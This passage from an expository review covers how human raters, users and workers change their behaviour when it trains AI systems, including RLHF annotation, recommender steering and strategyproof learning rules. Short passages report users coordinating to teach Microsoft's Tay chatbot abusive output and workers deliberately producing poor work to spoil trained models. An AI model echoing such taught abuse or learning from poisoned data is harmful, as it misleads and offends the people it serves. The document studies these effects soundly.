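All these studies come from one research group and use one game with a strong fairness norm. They show that knowing their choices will train a model can change what people choose, but we can't tell from them whether the same would happen when someone picks a film or a flight.

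Outside the laboratory, people can often refuse to take part. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) note in *Opting In?* that privacy rules increasingly require organisations to disclose AI training and ask for consent. People who agree may differ from people who don't, so a company comparing the two groups could mistake that difference for the effect of knowing about the training.

### What a rater thinks the question is

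Annotators asked "Which output is better?" face a much vaguer question than players in the ultimatum game, who know what it means to accept an offer. Suppose a chatbot gives two answers to a question about headache tablets, one short and cheerful and the other a dry list of warnings. An annotator may enjoy the cheerful answer more but suspect that the company would prefer the warnings. She may also notice that only one answer gives the right dose. Her choice depends on whether she takes "better" to mean more enjoyable, closer to what the company wants, or more accurate.

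Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that annotators can play in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

- **Extension:** annotators apply the designers' own judgment to cases that the designers have no time to consider. If the designers disagree with an answer, they can simply overrule it.
- **Evidence:** annotators tell the designers about something that doesn't depend on the designers' opinion. It may be a fact, such as the correct dose, or the views of a community, such as which words people find offensive.
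- **Authority:** annotators have some right to decide how the system behaves, much like members of a small legislature. Their answers count because of whom they represent, even if there is no correct answer.

This scheme has no separate role for personal taste. Coyne suggests that asking an annotator only which output she prefers can be read as letting her decide, which is closest to authority. He doesn't think a single annotator has that authority just because a company hired her. Such authority would require a random or representative group, and the designers would have to agree to be bound by its answers.

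The wording of a question can encourage people to take one of these roles. "Which best fits company policy?" suggests extension, and "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" asks for evidence about other people. Coyne's example for authority is "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?"

The last question reminds annotators what their answers will do, which suggests another way that knowing about training could change a rating. Someone might laugh at a rude joke but vote against a chatbot telling it to everybody. She is now rating whether the chatbot should tell the joke, not whether she finds it funny, so her rating can change without her lying or changing her taste. Once she thinks of her answer as a vote, she may also be tempted to exaggerate it to outweigh the other voters.

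If annotators interpret the question differently, the reward model may not represent any of them. Suppose 70% of annotators answer the headache question by taste, and 80% of these choose the cheerful answer. The other 30% answer by what they think the company wants, and only 10% of these choose it. The cheerful answer then gets 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 59% of the votes, which the Bradley-Terry formula turns into a lead of ln(0.59 / 0.41), or about 0.36 points. If everybody had answered by taste, it would have led by 1.39 points. If everybody had answered by what they thought the company wanted, it would have trailed by 2.20. More annotators would make the 0.36 more precise, but it still wouldn't measure either the annotators' taste or their beliefs about what the company wants.

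Coyne calls this problem fragmentation and thinks it may partly explain why annotators often disagree. He also finds that developers have used annotators in different ways. The OpenAI researchers behind InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, said in 2022 that they were aligning it to their own preferences. When selecting annotators, they favored applicants who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. In work from the same year, Anthropic researchers mostly let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. But they also discussed hard cases with annotators, which Coyne thinks diluted the annotators' independent judgment.

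Coyne recommends asking about each quality separately and choosing the annotators' role to suit it. The company could decide on the chatbot's tone, people with relevant knowledge could check the dose, and a representative group could decide whether the chatbot should take sides on a political controversy. His argument is conceptual, and he calls for experiments on how instructions change annotators' judgments.

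### Teaching raters the rule an algorithm assumes

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, ran experiments of this kind with a simple driving game instead of a chatbot. A van moves across a grid to make a delivery. Reaching the destination earns 50 points, hitting a sheep loses 50, and either one ends the game. Each move subtracts 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick, and the grid also has coins to collect and roadblocks to avoid. The researchers taught all the participants these values, then asked them to compare short paths, most of them three moves long.

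"Which path do you prefer?" has at least two sensible answers here. One rule, called partial return, picks the path with more points so far, and most RLHF algorithms assume it. Another rule, called regret, picks the path that gives up less of what the van could have earned:

regret = V(start) − (points so far + V(end))

V is the largest number of points that the van can still earn from a given square. Suppose the destination is five moves away, and the only route crosses three brick squares and one ordinary square before reaching it. The best possible total is −6 − 1 + 50 = 43. A van that drives over the three brick squares has −6 points so far but can still finish with 43, so its regret is 0. A van that drives three squares the wrong way on ordinary road has only −3 points so far, but it has to come back, so it can finish with at most 37 and its regret is 6. The van going the wrong way therefore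 has the higher partial return despite its greater regret.

In the first experiment, the researchers showed either the points so far or the regret beside each path, without telling people to use these numbers. In the second, they taught people to calculate one of the two quantities, let them practise with feedback, and then asked directly which path scored higher on it. For regret, they used the "biggest possible final score", which gives the same ranking when both paths start from the same square. In the third, they taught the rule in the van game and then tested people in a new game about a spaceship.

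The table gives the percentage of answers that matched each rule, compared with a control group that had no such help.

| What the researchers did | Rule | People helped / control group | Match in control group | Match with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the numbers | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Displayed the numbers | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Taught the rule | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
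| Taught the rule | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Taught the rule, then changed the game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Taught the rule, then changed the game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |

Showing people the numbers changed their choices a lot, but a developer could rarely do this, because anyone who can calculate the numbers already knows the reward function. Teaching is more practical, and it worked in all but one case, when people learned the regret rule and then had to learn a new game. They found it harder to concentrate than people who had learned partial return, and they rated their ability to apply the rule lower. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect they were tired.

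Changing only the question had much less effect. With nine people in each group, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" shifted answers slightly but statistically significantly towards partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not significantly shift them towards regret. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" because they wanted people to consider where the van ended up, including any luck in the tunnels. Answers instead shifted significantly towards regret, which ignores luck.

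The teaching and question experiments were small. Each group's hundreds of answers came from only nine or ten people, and the significance tests compared answers rather than people. The researchers also excluded many participants who misunderstood the game or weren't paying attention. In the second experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 people from both the control group and the partial-return group, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group, so learning about regret may have helped people understand the game. Better understanding can't be the whole effect, though, because people who learned partial return moved towards it and away from regret.

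### Better measurement or a different preference

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their interventions change how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. This is plausible in the driving game, because everybody had learned the same point values and both rules are ways of reporting on those values. People's answers become more useful if the learning algorithm assumes the same rule that they are using.

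But participants agreed more with regret than with partial return. In the second experiment, people who had learned regret rated their agreement with it at 6.3 on average, on a scale from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"). People who had learned partial return rated their agreement with it at 4.2, although they followed it in about three-quarters of their answers. Some of them probably chose paths they didn't think were better. A learner that treated those answers as free expressions of preference would learn the instructions as well as the person's opinion.

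This risk is greater with chatbots, because nobody gives annotators a table of points. Telling annotators to judge answers by accuracy might help those who weren't sure what to judge, but it could also make them ignore a cruel tone they would otherwise have marked down. In Coyne's terms, teaching annotators a rule moves them towards extension, because the designers have decided what "better" means. That is reasonable if the designers disclose this, but they can't then present the result as what the public prefers.

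Even when people follow the assumed rule, the algorithm may not learn the right goal. In the second experiment, people who had learned partial return followed it more closely than the control group did, but the algorithm learned worse reward functions from their answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a weakness in the rule. Suppose a learner adds 2 points to the value of every move. Any two three-move paths then gain 6 points each, so every comparison between them stays the same. But an ordinary move now earns 1 point instead of losing 1, so the best plan is to drive around forever. Paths that end early can reveal the mistake, but only 72 of the 500 pairs included one. Milli and Dragan similarly found that when learning from demonstrations, a model that predicted people better could still lead to worse conclusions about what they wanted.

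Developers could instead change the algorithm to fit the people. In every control group in the table, answers matched regret more often than partial return. In the second experiment, switching the assumed rule from partial return to regret would have raised the match from 53.7% to 68.8% without any teaching. Teaching people regret added another 6.6 percentage points. So it makes sense to look for the rule people already follow before training them to use another.

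### Choices that instruct an agent

A person who wants an AI agent to act for her can describe her preferences in words or let the agent learn from her choices. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared the two methods using lotteries (gambles with known prizes and probabilities). Their analysis covers 267 people.

Each participant first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote a prompt describing how an agent should choose for her. Participants knew that their choices and prompts would be used to instruct AI agents. Ellis and Huang gave the participant's choices to one copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 and her prompt to another. Each copy then predicted what she would choose in 13 new pairs.

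The agent given a person's choices predicted 74% of their new decisions correctly, compared with 71% for the agent given their prompt. A model that knew nothing about the person got 65%, so over 13 decisions the choices added about 1.2 correct predictions and the prompt about 0.8. The difference between the two methods is statistically reliable but small, and prompts did better than choices for 28% of people. Two choices were enough to match the average prompt, if they weren't too easy.

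The main problem seems to be that people find it hard to describe their preferences. When Claude wrote the prompts itself from people's first 13 choices, accuracy rose to 73%, not significantly different from using the choices directly. The accuracy gap between choices and people's own prompts was also wider for those whose choices broke the standard theory of rational choice more often. For example, someone might prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair only divides both chances by four, so under the standard theory her preference shouldn't change. If she writes "I like to play it safe", the agent will get the second pair wrong, whereas her choices could reveal the pattern.

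Ellis and Huang told people that their first 13 choices would instruct an agent, but not that their later choices would test it. If people had known, they might have tried to help the agents look accurate. Someone who had written "always take the safer option" might have picked a safe lottery when she wanted to gamble. Her choice would have matched the agent's prediction only because she was following her own prompt.

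Hiding the purpose makes the later choices a better test of the agents, but the study doesn't measure how knowing about an agent changes people's choices. All the participants knew about the agent in the first part and were unaware of the test in the second. The lotteries also differed between the parts, and the order was always the same, so a change in someone's choices could have several causes. To measure the effect of knowing, researchers would have to give two groups the same lotteries and tell only one group that an agent would learn from its choices.

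The payments could have encouraged people to teach the agent. The bonus came from either an agent's decision or the person's own decision in the second part, and never directly from the first 13 choices. A person could therefore make her preferences look simpler than they were in the first part, without directly reducing her bonus, if she thought this would help the agent. But she had little reason to mislead it, because it chose lotteries only for her and its mistakes could reduce her bonus.

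## How users steer systems that learn from their use

People who use a music or video service teach an algorithm through their choices too, but they do it for years and usually while trying to enjoy themselves. Every play, skip or "like" affects what the service offers next.

### This song or the next ten

Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, distinguish two kinds of user. A naive user does whatever brings the most enjoyment from the item on the screen. A strategic user also considers how that behaviour will affect later recommendations. In the paper on their music-player experiment, Cen and colleagues write the two rules roughly as follows:

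Naive: choose the behaviour B that maximises U(Z, B)

Strategic: choose the way of behaving that maximises the expected value of U(Z₁, B₁) + U(Z₂, B₂) + … + U(Z_T, B_T)

Z is an item, such as a song, B is what the user does with it, U is how much she enjoys the result, and T is the number of items. The strategic user needs a belief about the algorithm because the later items depend on what she does with the earlier ones. That belief can guide her behaviour even if it is wrong. If there is only one item, the two rules are identical.

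Suppose a sea shanty comes on and a listener likes it. Playing it is worth 3 points to her and skipping it is worth nothing. She believes that if she plays it, the next ten songs will be shanties, worth 1 point each because she will tire of them. If she skips it, she expects ten songs from her usual mix, worth 2 points each.

| What she does | This song | Next ten songs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
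| Plays it | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Skips it | 0 | 20 | 20 |

A naive listener plays the song and a strategic one skips it. If the strategic listener had time for only two more songs, she would play it too, since 3 + 2 is more than 0 + 4. If she believed that the algorithm learned only from likes, she could play the song without liking it and get 23 points.

A learner designed to treat her as naive will misread the skip. If its prior gives equal probability to the song being worth 3 points or −3 to her, and it applies the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, it will assign a 95% probability to her disliking the song.

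The 2023 model differs slightly in that its strategic user cares about what the service will offer in the long run, once its estimate of her has stopped changing. A company therefore can't remove the incentive just by delaying its use of new data.

### The music-player experiment

A naive user should behave the same way whatever she hears about the algorithm or future recommendations. Cen and colleagues built a music player to test this. They recruited 750 people online and analysed data from 657, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved in extremely unusual ways.

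Each participant listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The songs were picked at random from the top songs of 16 genres, so nothing a participant did affected the next song. If participants' actions had affected it, differences in the songs could have explained differences in behaviour.

The researchers varied two things independently. For the first, the Incentive condition, they led half the participants to expect personal recommendations afterwards and told the rest that the study was about what people in general like.

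The second, the Information condition, was what people knew about the algorithm. In the first session, everybody used the player as they would a service like Spotify. Before the second session, the researchers told one group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes. They told another group that it would give more weight to "dwell time", the time people spent on each song, and told the third group nothing new.

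People in the likes group liked or disliked an average of 11.7 songs, about 1.8 times the dwell-time group's 6.4 (the paper's abstract gives 1.9). Compared with people who were told nothing new, the likes group rated 2.9 more songs and the dwell-time group 3.0 fewer.

The effects on dwell time were weaker. A strategic user who knows that dwell time matters might stay longer on songs she wants more of and leave the others quickly, which would make her listening times more uneven. Listening times were somewhat more uneven in the dwell-time group and more even in the likes group, but neither difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The average time per song didn't differ significantly either.

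Expecting recommendations had clearer effects. People who expected them rated 3.6 more songs, skipped 3.0 more times within the first five seconds of a song, and clicked the player's other controls 6.9 more times. They also spent less time on each song, and their listening times varied less. They seem to have moved quickly through the songs to give the algorithm more to learn from, rather than staying with the songs they enjoyed as a naive listener would.

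Cen and colleagues found no strong evidence that information about how the algorithm learns mattered more to people who expected recommendations. This doesn't fit the model well, because people who will get no recommendations have no personal reason to care how the algorithm learns. Cen and colleagues suggest that people already assume likes are the best way to influence an algorithm. People who expected no recommendations may also have wanted the study to record their tastes accurately, or may have taken the information as a hint about how to behave. The effect of expecting recommendations is therefore better evidence of steering than the effect of the information is.

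### Other explanations for the results

Participants sometimes guess what researchers hope to see and act accordingly, an effect psychologists call experimenter demand. Cen and colleagues argue that this can't be the main explanation for their results. No participant saw both descriptions of the study, so it would have been hard to guess that the researchers were comparing them. Expecting recommendations also changed how often people clicked on controls that the instructions never mentioned.

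They also point out that people in the dwell-time group gave fewer likes, although their instructions didn't mention likes. This is less convincing, because saying that an algorithm will weight dwell time more heavily implies that likes will count for less. The paper also describes the change in the likes group's dwell-time variation as significant, but it wasn't significant by the paper's own corrected test.

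Another argument is that age groups responded differently. Expecting recommendations led participants under 35 to make 5.6 more quick skips and older participants only 1.3 more, and there is no obvious reason why a wish to please the researchers would affect younger people more. But people who expected to judge recommendations at the end may have paid more attention to the music, and that alone could have made them click more.

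People who often used music services rated 4.7 more songs when they expected recommendations, compared with 1.5 more among people who rarely used such services. This fits the model, since frequent users have more to gain from good recommendations, although they may also have been more comfortable with the controls.

After the sessions, the researchers asked participants whether they ever tried to "talk" to the algorithms on the services they used or hide things from them. About 47% clearly described doing so, 28% did not, and the rest were unclear. These figures are rough. ChatGPT sorted the written answers in ten separate sessions, and the 47% has a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question also gave examples of steering, which could have influenced the answers.

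Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, surveyed 100 TikTok users in the United States. Nearly 60% said they did something to influence their future feed. Roughly 30% said they would watch a wider range of videos in a private mode that did not record their activity.

*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023), by contrast, says that strategic behaviour by users is probably limited and mostly cooperative, as when fans promote a favourite artist. The experiment and the surveys suggest that steering is more common than that, but many of the people who described it did seem to be cooperating.

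### Helping a system and misleading it

One participant in the music study gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, because they loved the band and wanted more punk. Another said that on YouTube they clicked "like" on things they didn't enjoy and "dislike" on things they did, to keep the algorithm from learning exactly what they wanted. Both gave false ratings, but the first was trying to improve the service's picture of their tastes, while the second was trying to distort it.

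Whether the Blink-182 fan's thumbs-up helps depends on how the service uses it. If the service uses it only to choose that person's next songs, it should find the right music sooner. If the service also adds up everyone's ratings to decide which songs are good, it will overrate this song and recommend it to other listeners.

Other participants kept some activity out of their record by searching in a private window or opening links from friends in a separate account. Excluding a friend's taste makes the record more accurate, but it becomes less complete when users hide their own interests. One TikTok user in the survey by Haupt and colleagues was keenly interested in religion but preferred to pursue it somewhere less frivolous. TikTok might wrongly infer that this person didn't care about religion, but it would be right not to recommend religious videos.

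Some people deliberately teach a system to behave badly. In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot designed to learn from conversations with people on Twitter. Microsoft withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist and abusive messages, and blamed a coordinated attack. Some of these messages didn't come from teaching, because Tay would also repeat a user's words on request. The strategic-user model describes the attackers only if we count the spectacle as something they enjoyed, since they weren't trying to get better conversation for themselves.

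### Why old data can mispredict a new algorithm

Steering can benefit both the user and the company until the company changes its algorithm. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry show this with a service that divides films into horror and comedy and assumes that each user likes only horror, only comedy, or everything. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that there are ten films of each kind and one user enjoys eight of the horror films and six of the comedies. The company earns money whenever she clicks on a film.

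If a viewer clicks on every film she enjoys, the service predicts that she will like everything and offers her all 20 films equally often. She enjoys 14 of them (70%). If she never clicks on a comedy, the service offers her almost only horror, and she enjoys 80% of what it offers. The company also gains, because she clicks on a larger share of its offers.

The company now considers removing eight films it regards as toxic. Four are among the horror films she enjoys, and four are comedies she doesn't enjoy.

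| What she clicks on | Share she enjoys now | Share she would enjoy after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Every film she enjoys | 14 of 20 (70%) | 10 of 12 (83%) |
| Only horror films she enjoys | 8 of 10 (80%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| Only comedies she enjoys | 6 of 10 (60%) | 6 of 6 (100%) |

The company has recorded her clicking on eight of the ten horror films and no comedies, so it predicts that the planned removal of films will cut her click rate from 80% to 67%, and it may abandon the plan. But she would respond to the removal by clicking only on comedies. The service occasionally offers a film at random, so it would notice the change, and she would end up clicking on everything it offered. If she had been naive, the records would have included all 14 films she enjoys, and the company would have correctly predicted a rise from 70% to 83%.

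Cen, Ilyas and Mądry prove that such predictions can be badly wrong even if the company can model any pattern of clicks almost exactly and the new algorithm is nearly identical to the old one. A small change to the algorithm can make a different way of steering it slightly better for the user, who then suddenly behaves quite differently. The proof shows that some small change will cause this problem for some possible user, but not that most changes will cause it for most users.

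A more detailed model of users can also make recommendations worse. If the company added a fourth type of user whose clicks more closely matched this woman's selective ones, the service might assign her to that type and offer her films she liked less. She would then need to steer it another way, perhaps by clicking less.

Steering also affects comparisons between algorithms. If people click "like" more often when a company tries a new algorithm, they may be doing so because the suggestions are worse and they are trying to correct them, as Cen and colleagues point out. The company might then wrongly conclude that people prefer the new algorithm. Switching to a signal that people don't know about may help only for a while, because once users learn that a service tracks how long they look at a post, for example, they can steer with that too.

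### How minority users come to exaggerate

A service that sorts people into groups gives them a reason to look like typical members of their own group. Haupt and colleagues model a service that shows each new user a mixture of videos and then chooses one type to recommend. They assume that the service has the same goals as its users, so any problems in the model don't come from a conflict of interest.

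In the main example, some videos appeal only to the majority, some only to the minority, and some are mainstream. Suppose minority users enjoy 90% of mainstream videos and 90% of minority videos. Watching a video is worth 1 point if the user enjoys it and −1 if she doesn't. The early mixture contains one video on average and is equally likely to include each type. Later recommendations count twice as much as this mixture.

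Suppose the service recommends minority videos to anyone who has watched one, and also to anyone who has watched nothing. A minority user can gain 0.30 points on average by watching the mainstream videos she enjoys. But this gives her a 19% chance of watching a mainstream video and no minority one, in which case the service will classify her as a majority user. She would then lose 1.8 points, so the risk lowers her average by 0.35. She therefore does better to skip mainstream videos that she would have enjoyed.

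If the minority is small, the service might instead recommend majority videos to anyone who hasn't watched a minority one. A minority user can then identify herself only by watching a minority video. If she also watches the 10% of minority videos she doesn't enjoy, she loses 0.033 points on average. But her chance of being recognised rises from 25.9% to 28.3%, which is worth 0.044 points.

Haupt and colleagues present an equilibrium in which minority users watch minority videos they dislike and also skip everything else, but the paper's rule for the service doesn't support this equilibrium. Under that rule, a minority user who skips everything else gets minority videos anyway, so she has no reason to watch ones she dislikes. The calculations above show that each kind of exaggeration can still make sense on its own.

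Exaggeration can also harm other members of the group. If most minority users watch every minority video and nothing else, the service learns this pattern and may fail to recognise a member who just watches what she enjoys. Haupt and colleagues argue that each member would do at least as well if the others in her group watched only what they enjoyed. One remedy they propose is an automatic private mode, in which the service promises to ignore views of mainstream videos. Minority users could then watch those videos without affecting their recommendations, but the service would have less evidence about which users belonged to the minority.

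Their survey gives some evidence that people steer by stereotype. When asked what they would watch to see less make-up content, most participants chose American football in one scenario and weightlifting in another. More than half explained their choices across the scenarios by citing associations with gender. But the scenarios were hypothetical, and the survey didn't test whether minority users exaggerate more than others.

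Minority users may also have more to correct. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) describes a service that relies on a simplified summary of all its users' tastes. The summary can capture the majority's tastes perfectly while losing the minority's, and the service can then recommend popular items that minority users don't like. The paper studies when users can fix this by acting together.

### Workers whose records train a model

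Listeners usually gain when a service understands them, but workers may lose when a company's AI learns what they know, because the company then needs them less. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) models this over two periods. Workers first decide how much of their expertise to reveal in records of their work, and later renegotiate their pay.

Suppose a worker will produce 100 next year, and she and her employer split equally whatever she adds beyond what the employer could produce without her. With no AI to replace her, she adds the full 100 and earns 50. If an AI trained on her records could produce 60 in her place, she adds only 40 and earns 20. She therefore has a reason to keep her expertise out of the records, even though doing so lowers output now and makes the AI worse.

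In an experiment in early 2025, Cullen and colleagues showed 1,039 employed people in the United States a two-minute video about AI at work. Only one version explained that companies can train AI systems on records of what employees do. An index of people's unwillingness to share their expertise was 35% higher among those who saw that version. A second index measured whether they expected to work more slowly, do worse work or avoid monitored systems if their employer was watching. It was 19% higher, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

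These answers are only intentions. The participants all answered surveys for money, and the researchers also asked them for permission to use that day's responses to develop an AI that could do the same work. Nearly everyone agreed, and the video reduced agreement by only about 3%, a marginally significant effect.

A later version of the research found a much larger effect. It offered 971 people a $10 bonus for sharing their past survey data, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*. Of those who had seen a video about AI training, 41% refused, compared with 25% of those who had seen a video that didn't mention it. The later video said that AI could learn from participants' own survey responses, which may partly explain the difference between the two studies. Giving up $10 is better evidence than a stated intention, but refusing to share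 data is different from falsifying it.

Meta told thousands of employees in the United States that it would record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes to help train AI agents, according to Fast Company's *More than a third of workers say they're hoarding expertise*. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reports that they cannot opt out. Staff in this position could still keep their best methods off their work computers. Fast Company reports that more than a third of workers say they do something like this because they fear that the agents they train will replace them.

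In a survey by the AI company Writer and the research firm Workplace Intelligence, 29% of employees said they had sabotaged their company's AI strategy (Fortune, *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI*, 2026). This sabotage included refusing to use the company's tools and entering company information into unapproved ones, neither of which falsifies training data. Some people also deliberately produced poor work to make AI look ineffective, which could spoil a model trained on that work. We can't tell from the 29% figure how many people did this or whether any model learned from it.

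### The missing field tests

The experiments took place on a specially built music player and a website for paid surveys. Cen and colleagues call for field experiments on real services, where people have to work out for themselves how the algorithm learns. Their study couldn't show whether steering gets people better recommendations, because the songs were random. It also couldn't show how many people steer, because it measured only average differences and some people may have changed their behaviour in opposite directions.

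A video service could tell a random half of its users that nothing they watch in the next hour will affect their recommendations, while showing both halves the same selection. Any difference between what the two halves watched would be evidence of steering. The service should still keep the videos in everyone's viewing history, because otherwise the half who were told this might choose differently just because there would be no embarrassing record.

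A company could tell employees in some offices earlier than in others that their records are used to train AI. It could then compare the offices' records and measure the quality of the work separately, for example by checking whether customers' problems were solved. If employees' written explanations became shorter but customers were served just as well, the employees would probably be keeping knowledge out of the records rather than doing worse work.

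## When a false report pays, and which learning rules prevent it

A listener may skip a song she likes because of the rule the service uses to learn from her. Economists study how such rules affect behaviour. Their field, mechanism design, is best known for its work on auctions and elections, but its methods can also be used to work out when people benefit from a false report and what designers have to give up to prevent that.

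### What it means for honesty to be best

Let r be a person's true reward function, so that r(x) is how good outcome x is for her. She reports a reward function to the learner, other people make reports of their own, and the learner's rule f turns all the reports into an outcome. The rule is strategyproof if

r(f(r, o)) ≥ r(f(r′, o))

for every true r, every false report r′ and every set of reports o from the other people. Honesty is then at least as good for her as any lie, even if the others are lying and she knows exactly what they said.

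Incentive compatibility is a weaker property. It requires only that honesty is best on average when everybody else is honest:

E[r(f(r, t))] ≥ E[r(f(r′, t))]

Here t stands for the others' true reward functions, and E is the average over what she thinks they might be. She has to trust other people to be honest if the rule is only incentive compatible, but she doesn't need to think about them at all if it is strategyproof.

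Both definitions assume that people can report a whole reward function. Someone who demonstrates a task or picks one of two answers can't, so for her, being truthful means behaving as she would if no AI were learning from her.

### One person and one learner

Suppose a woman tells a thermostat what temperature she wants, and it heats the room to that temperature. She wants 21 degrees. If she says 21, she gets exactly what she wants, so no other answer can do better. The same argument works for any learner that picks whatever is best according to one person's report, because a true report leads it to pick what is best for that person.

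This no longer holds if the learner has another objective. Suppose an energy company programs the thermostat to set the temperature halfway between her request and 18 degrees. She wants 21, but asking for 21 gets her only 19.5, so she has to ask for 24. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) often includes a similar second objective, because developers penalise the language model for moving too far from where it started.

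A thermostat can also misinterpret her request even if its only objective is her comfort. If its designers assume that people overstate the temperature they want by 2 degrees, it will heat the room to 19 when she asks for 21, so she should ask for 23 if she wants 21.

The permitted answers can also be too coarse. Suppose she can say only "fine" or "warmer", and "warmer" raises the temperature by 3 degrees. She wants the room 1 degree warmer. The honest answer, "warmer", would leave it 2 degrees too hot, while "fine" would leave it only 1 degree too cold, so she says "fine".

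When the thermostat misreads her or allows only coarse answers, she gains from a false answer even though nobody's interests conflict, so even a helpful teacher may exaggerate. The woman in the paperclip example could make only three combinations of items, and the robot took two staples to mean that she liked staples much more than she did. If she could have typed "0.49", the robot would have made 50 of each item, as she wanted, and she could still have made two staples herself. A designer who sees people exaggerating should therefore check how the system reads their answers before concluding that they are trying to cheat it.

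### The revelation principle

A designer can achieve any outcome that people reach by exaggerating with a procedure that makes honesty their best strategy. Economists call this the revelation principle. The proof turns any procedure into a new one that asks people for their true preferences, then carries out the strategies they would have settled on under the original.

To get the temperature she wants from the energy company's thermostat, the woman doubles it and subtracts 18. A new thermostat could do this calculation itself before splitting the difference, so if she wanted 21, she would ask for 21 and get it. If lying to the new thermostat could help her, then a different request to the old one would have helped her too, and she would already have been making it.

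The example also shows that the old thermostat saved no energy when the user understood how it worked. A company that wants to save energy would do better to cap the temperature at 20 degrees and otherwise have the thermostat follow the user's request. The user then gets 20 whether she asks for 21 or 30, so she has no reason to lie.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) adapts an older result to show that every strategyproof rule in its model works like this thermostat. Each person faces a menu of outcomes that her own report can't change, and the rule gives her the one she likes best. The designer sets the menu when there is only one person, but when there are several, each person's menu also depends on what the others report.

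The revelation principle is less useful in practice than it sounds because the designer has to know which strategy people are using. A robot that corrects for teaching applies the same idea, and Milli and Dragan found that it did badly with people who weren't teaching.

### Averages and medians

When several people train one model and disagree about what it should do, they may have a reason to lie even if the learner interprets each person's feedback perfectly. Suppose three people are choosing how blunt a chatbot should be, from 0 (very gentle) to 1 (very blunt). Ana's ideal is 0.2, Ben's is 0.5 and Cleo's is 0.9, and each wants the result as close to their own ideal as possible.

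If the developers average honest reports, they get 0.53. Cleo wants 0.9, and she can raise the average to 0.57 by reporting 1 instead. If reports had no upper limit, she could report 2.0 and get exactly 0.9.

Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, found the same incentive when a robot learns from several people's demonstrations. A common method of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) matches the average of what the demonstrators did, such as how often they visited each place. A person's best false demonstration comes as close as possible to this target:

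N × (what she wants the robot to do) − (the sum of what the others did)

N is the number of people. For Cleo, this gives 3 × 0.9 − 0.7 = 2.0. Fickinger and colleagues also showed that a computer can find the best false demonstration quickly, so we can't rely on the difficulty of the calculation to keep people honest.

Ana can exaggerate too. If she reports 0, Ben reports 0.5 and Cleo reports 1, the average is 0.5, and none of them can get a result they prefer by changing only their own report. The exaggerations have nearly cancelled out, but the developers' records now show two people with extreme views that nobody holds. Exaggerations don't always cancel out. If three people's ideals are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, the person who wants 0.8 can report 0.4 while the others report 1, which makes the average exactly 0.8.

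Now suppose the developers take the median, the middle report, which is 0.5. Cleo's honest report is already above the median, so a higher one changes nothing, and one below 0.5 would move the median further from her ideal. The same is true for Ana in the other direction, and Ben already has what he wants. With this rule, nobody can gain by lying, whatever the others report.

The median ignores how far away the other people are. It would still be 0.5 if Cleo's ideal were 0.6. Whether this makes the result worse depends on how much people mind being far from their ideal. Compared with the honest average, the median is slightly better if each person's loss is the distance from their ideal (a total loss of 0.70 rather than 0.73) and slightly worse if the loss is the square of that distance (0.250 rather than 0.247).

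### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

The median works because everybody's preferences have a simple shape. In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that when people can have any preferences at all, the only strategyproof rules are dictatorships, in which one particular voter always gets her favourite. The theorem applies when each voter ranks the options, the rule picks a winner without any element of chance, and at least three options can win.

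The theorem leaves out votes between two options because majority voting already gives voters no reason to misreport their preference there. Voting for the option you like less can only help it win. With three options, a voter whose favourite can't win may do better by voting for her second choice.

Letting the rule use chance doesn't help much. As Fickinger and colleagues explain, Gibbard later proved that a strategyproof rule that uses chance must be a random mixture of two kinds of rule. One kind lets a single person choose from a set of lotteries, and the other has at most two possible outcomes.

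The theorem doesn't apply to the median here because it assumes that voters could rank the options in any order. Ana, Ben and Cleo have single-peaked preferences, which means that each has one ideal point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. If the options are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, none of these voters could rank 0.5 last. In 1980, the economist Hervé Moulin identified which rules are strategyproof for preferences like these. They include the median, and also the median taken after the designer adds some fixed votes.

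The median can fail to prevent false reports if even one person has preferences of a different shape. Suppose Cleo likes a blunt chatbot best and a gentle one second, but can't stand one halfway between. If she truthfully reports 0.9, the median is 0.5, her worst outcome. If she falsely reports 0.2, the median is 0.2, which she likes better.

A similar problem arises when a learner has to produce a whole ranking, as a reward model does when it scores many answers. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) considers rules that treat all voters equally and rank one option above another whenever every voter prefers it. It shows that no such rule is strategyproof with at least five options and an even number of voters, or with four options and a number of voters divisible by four.

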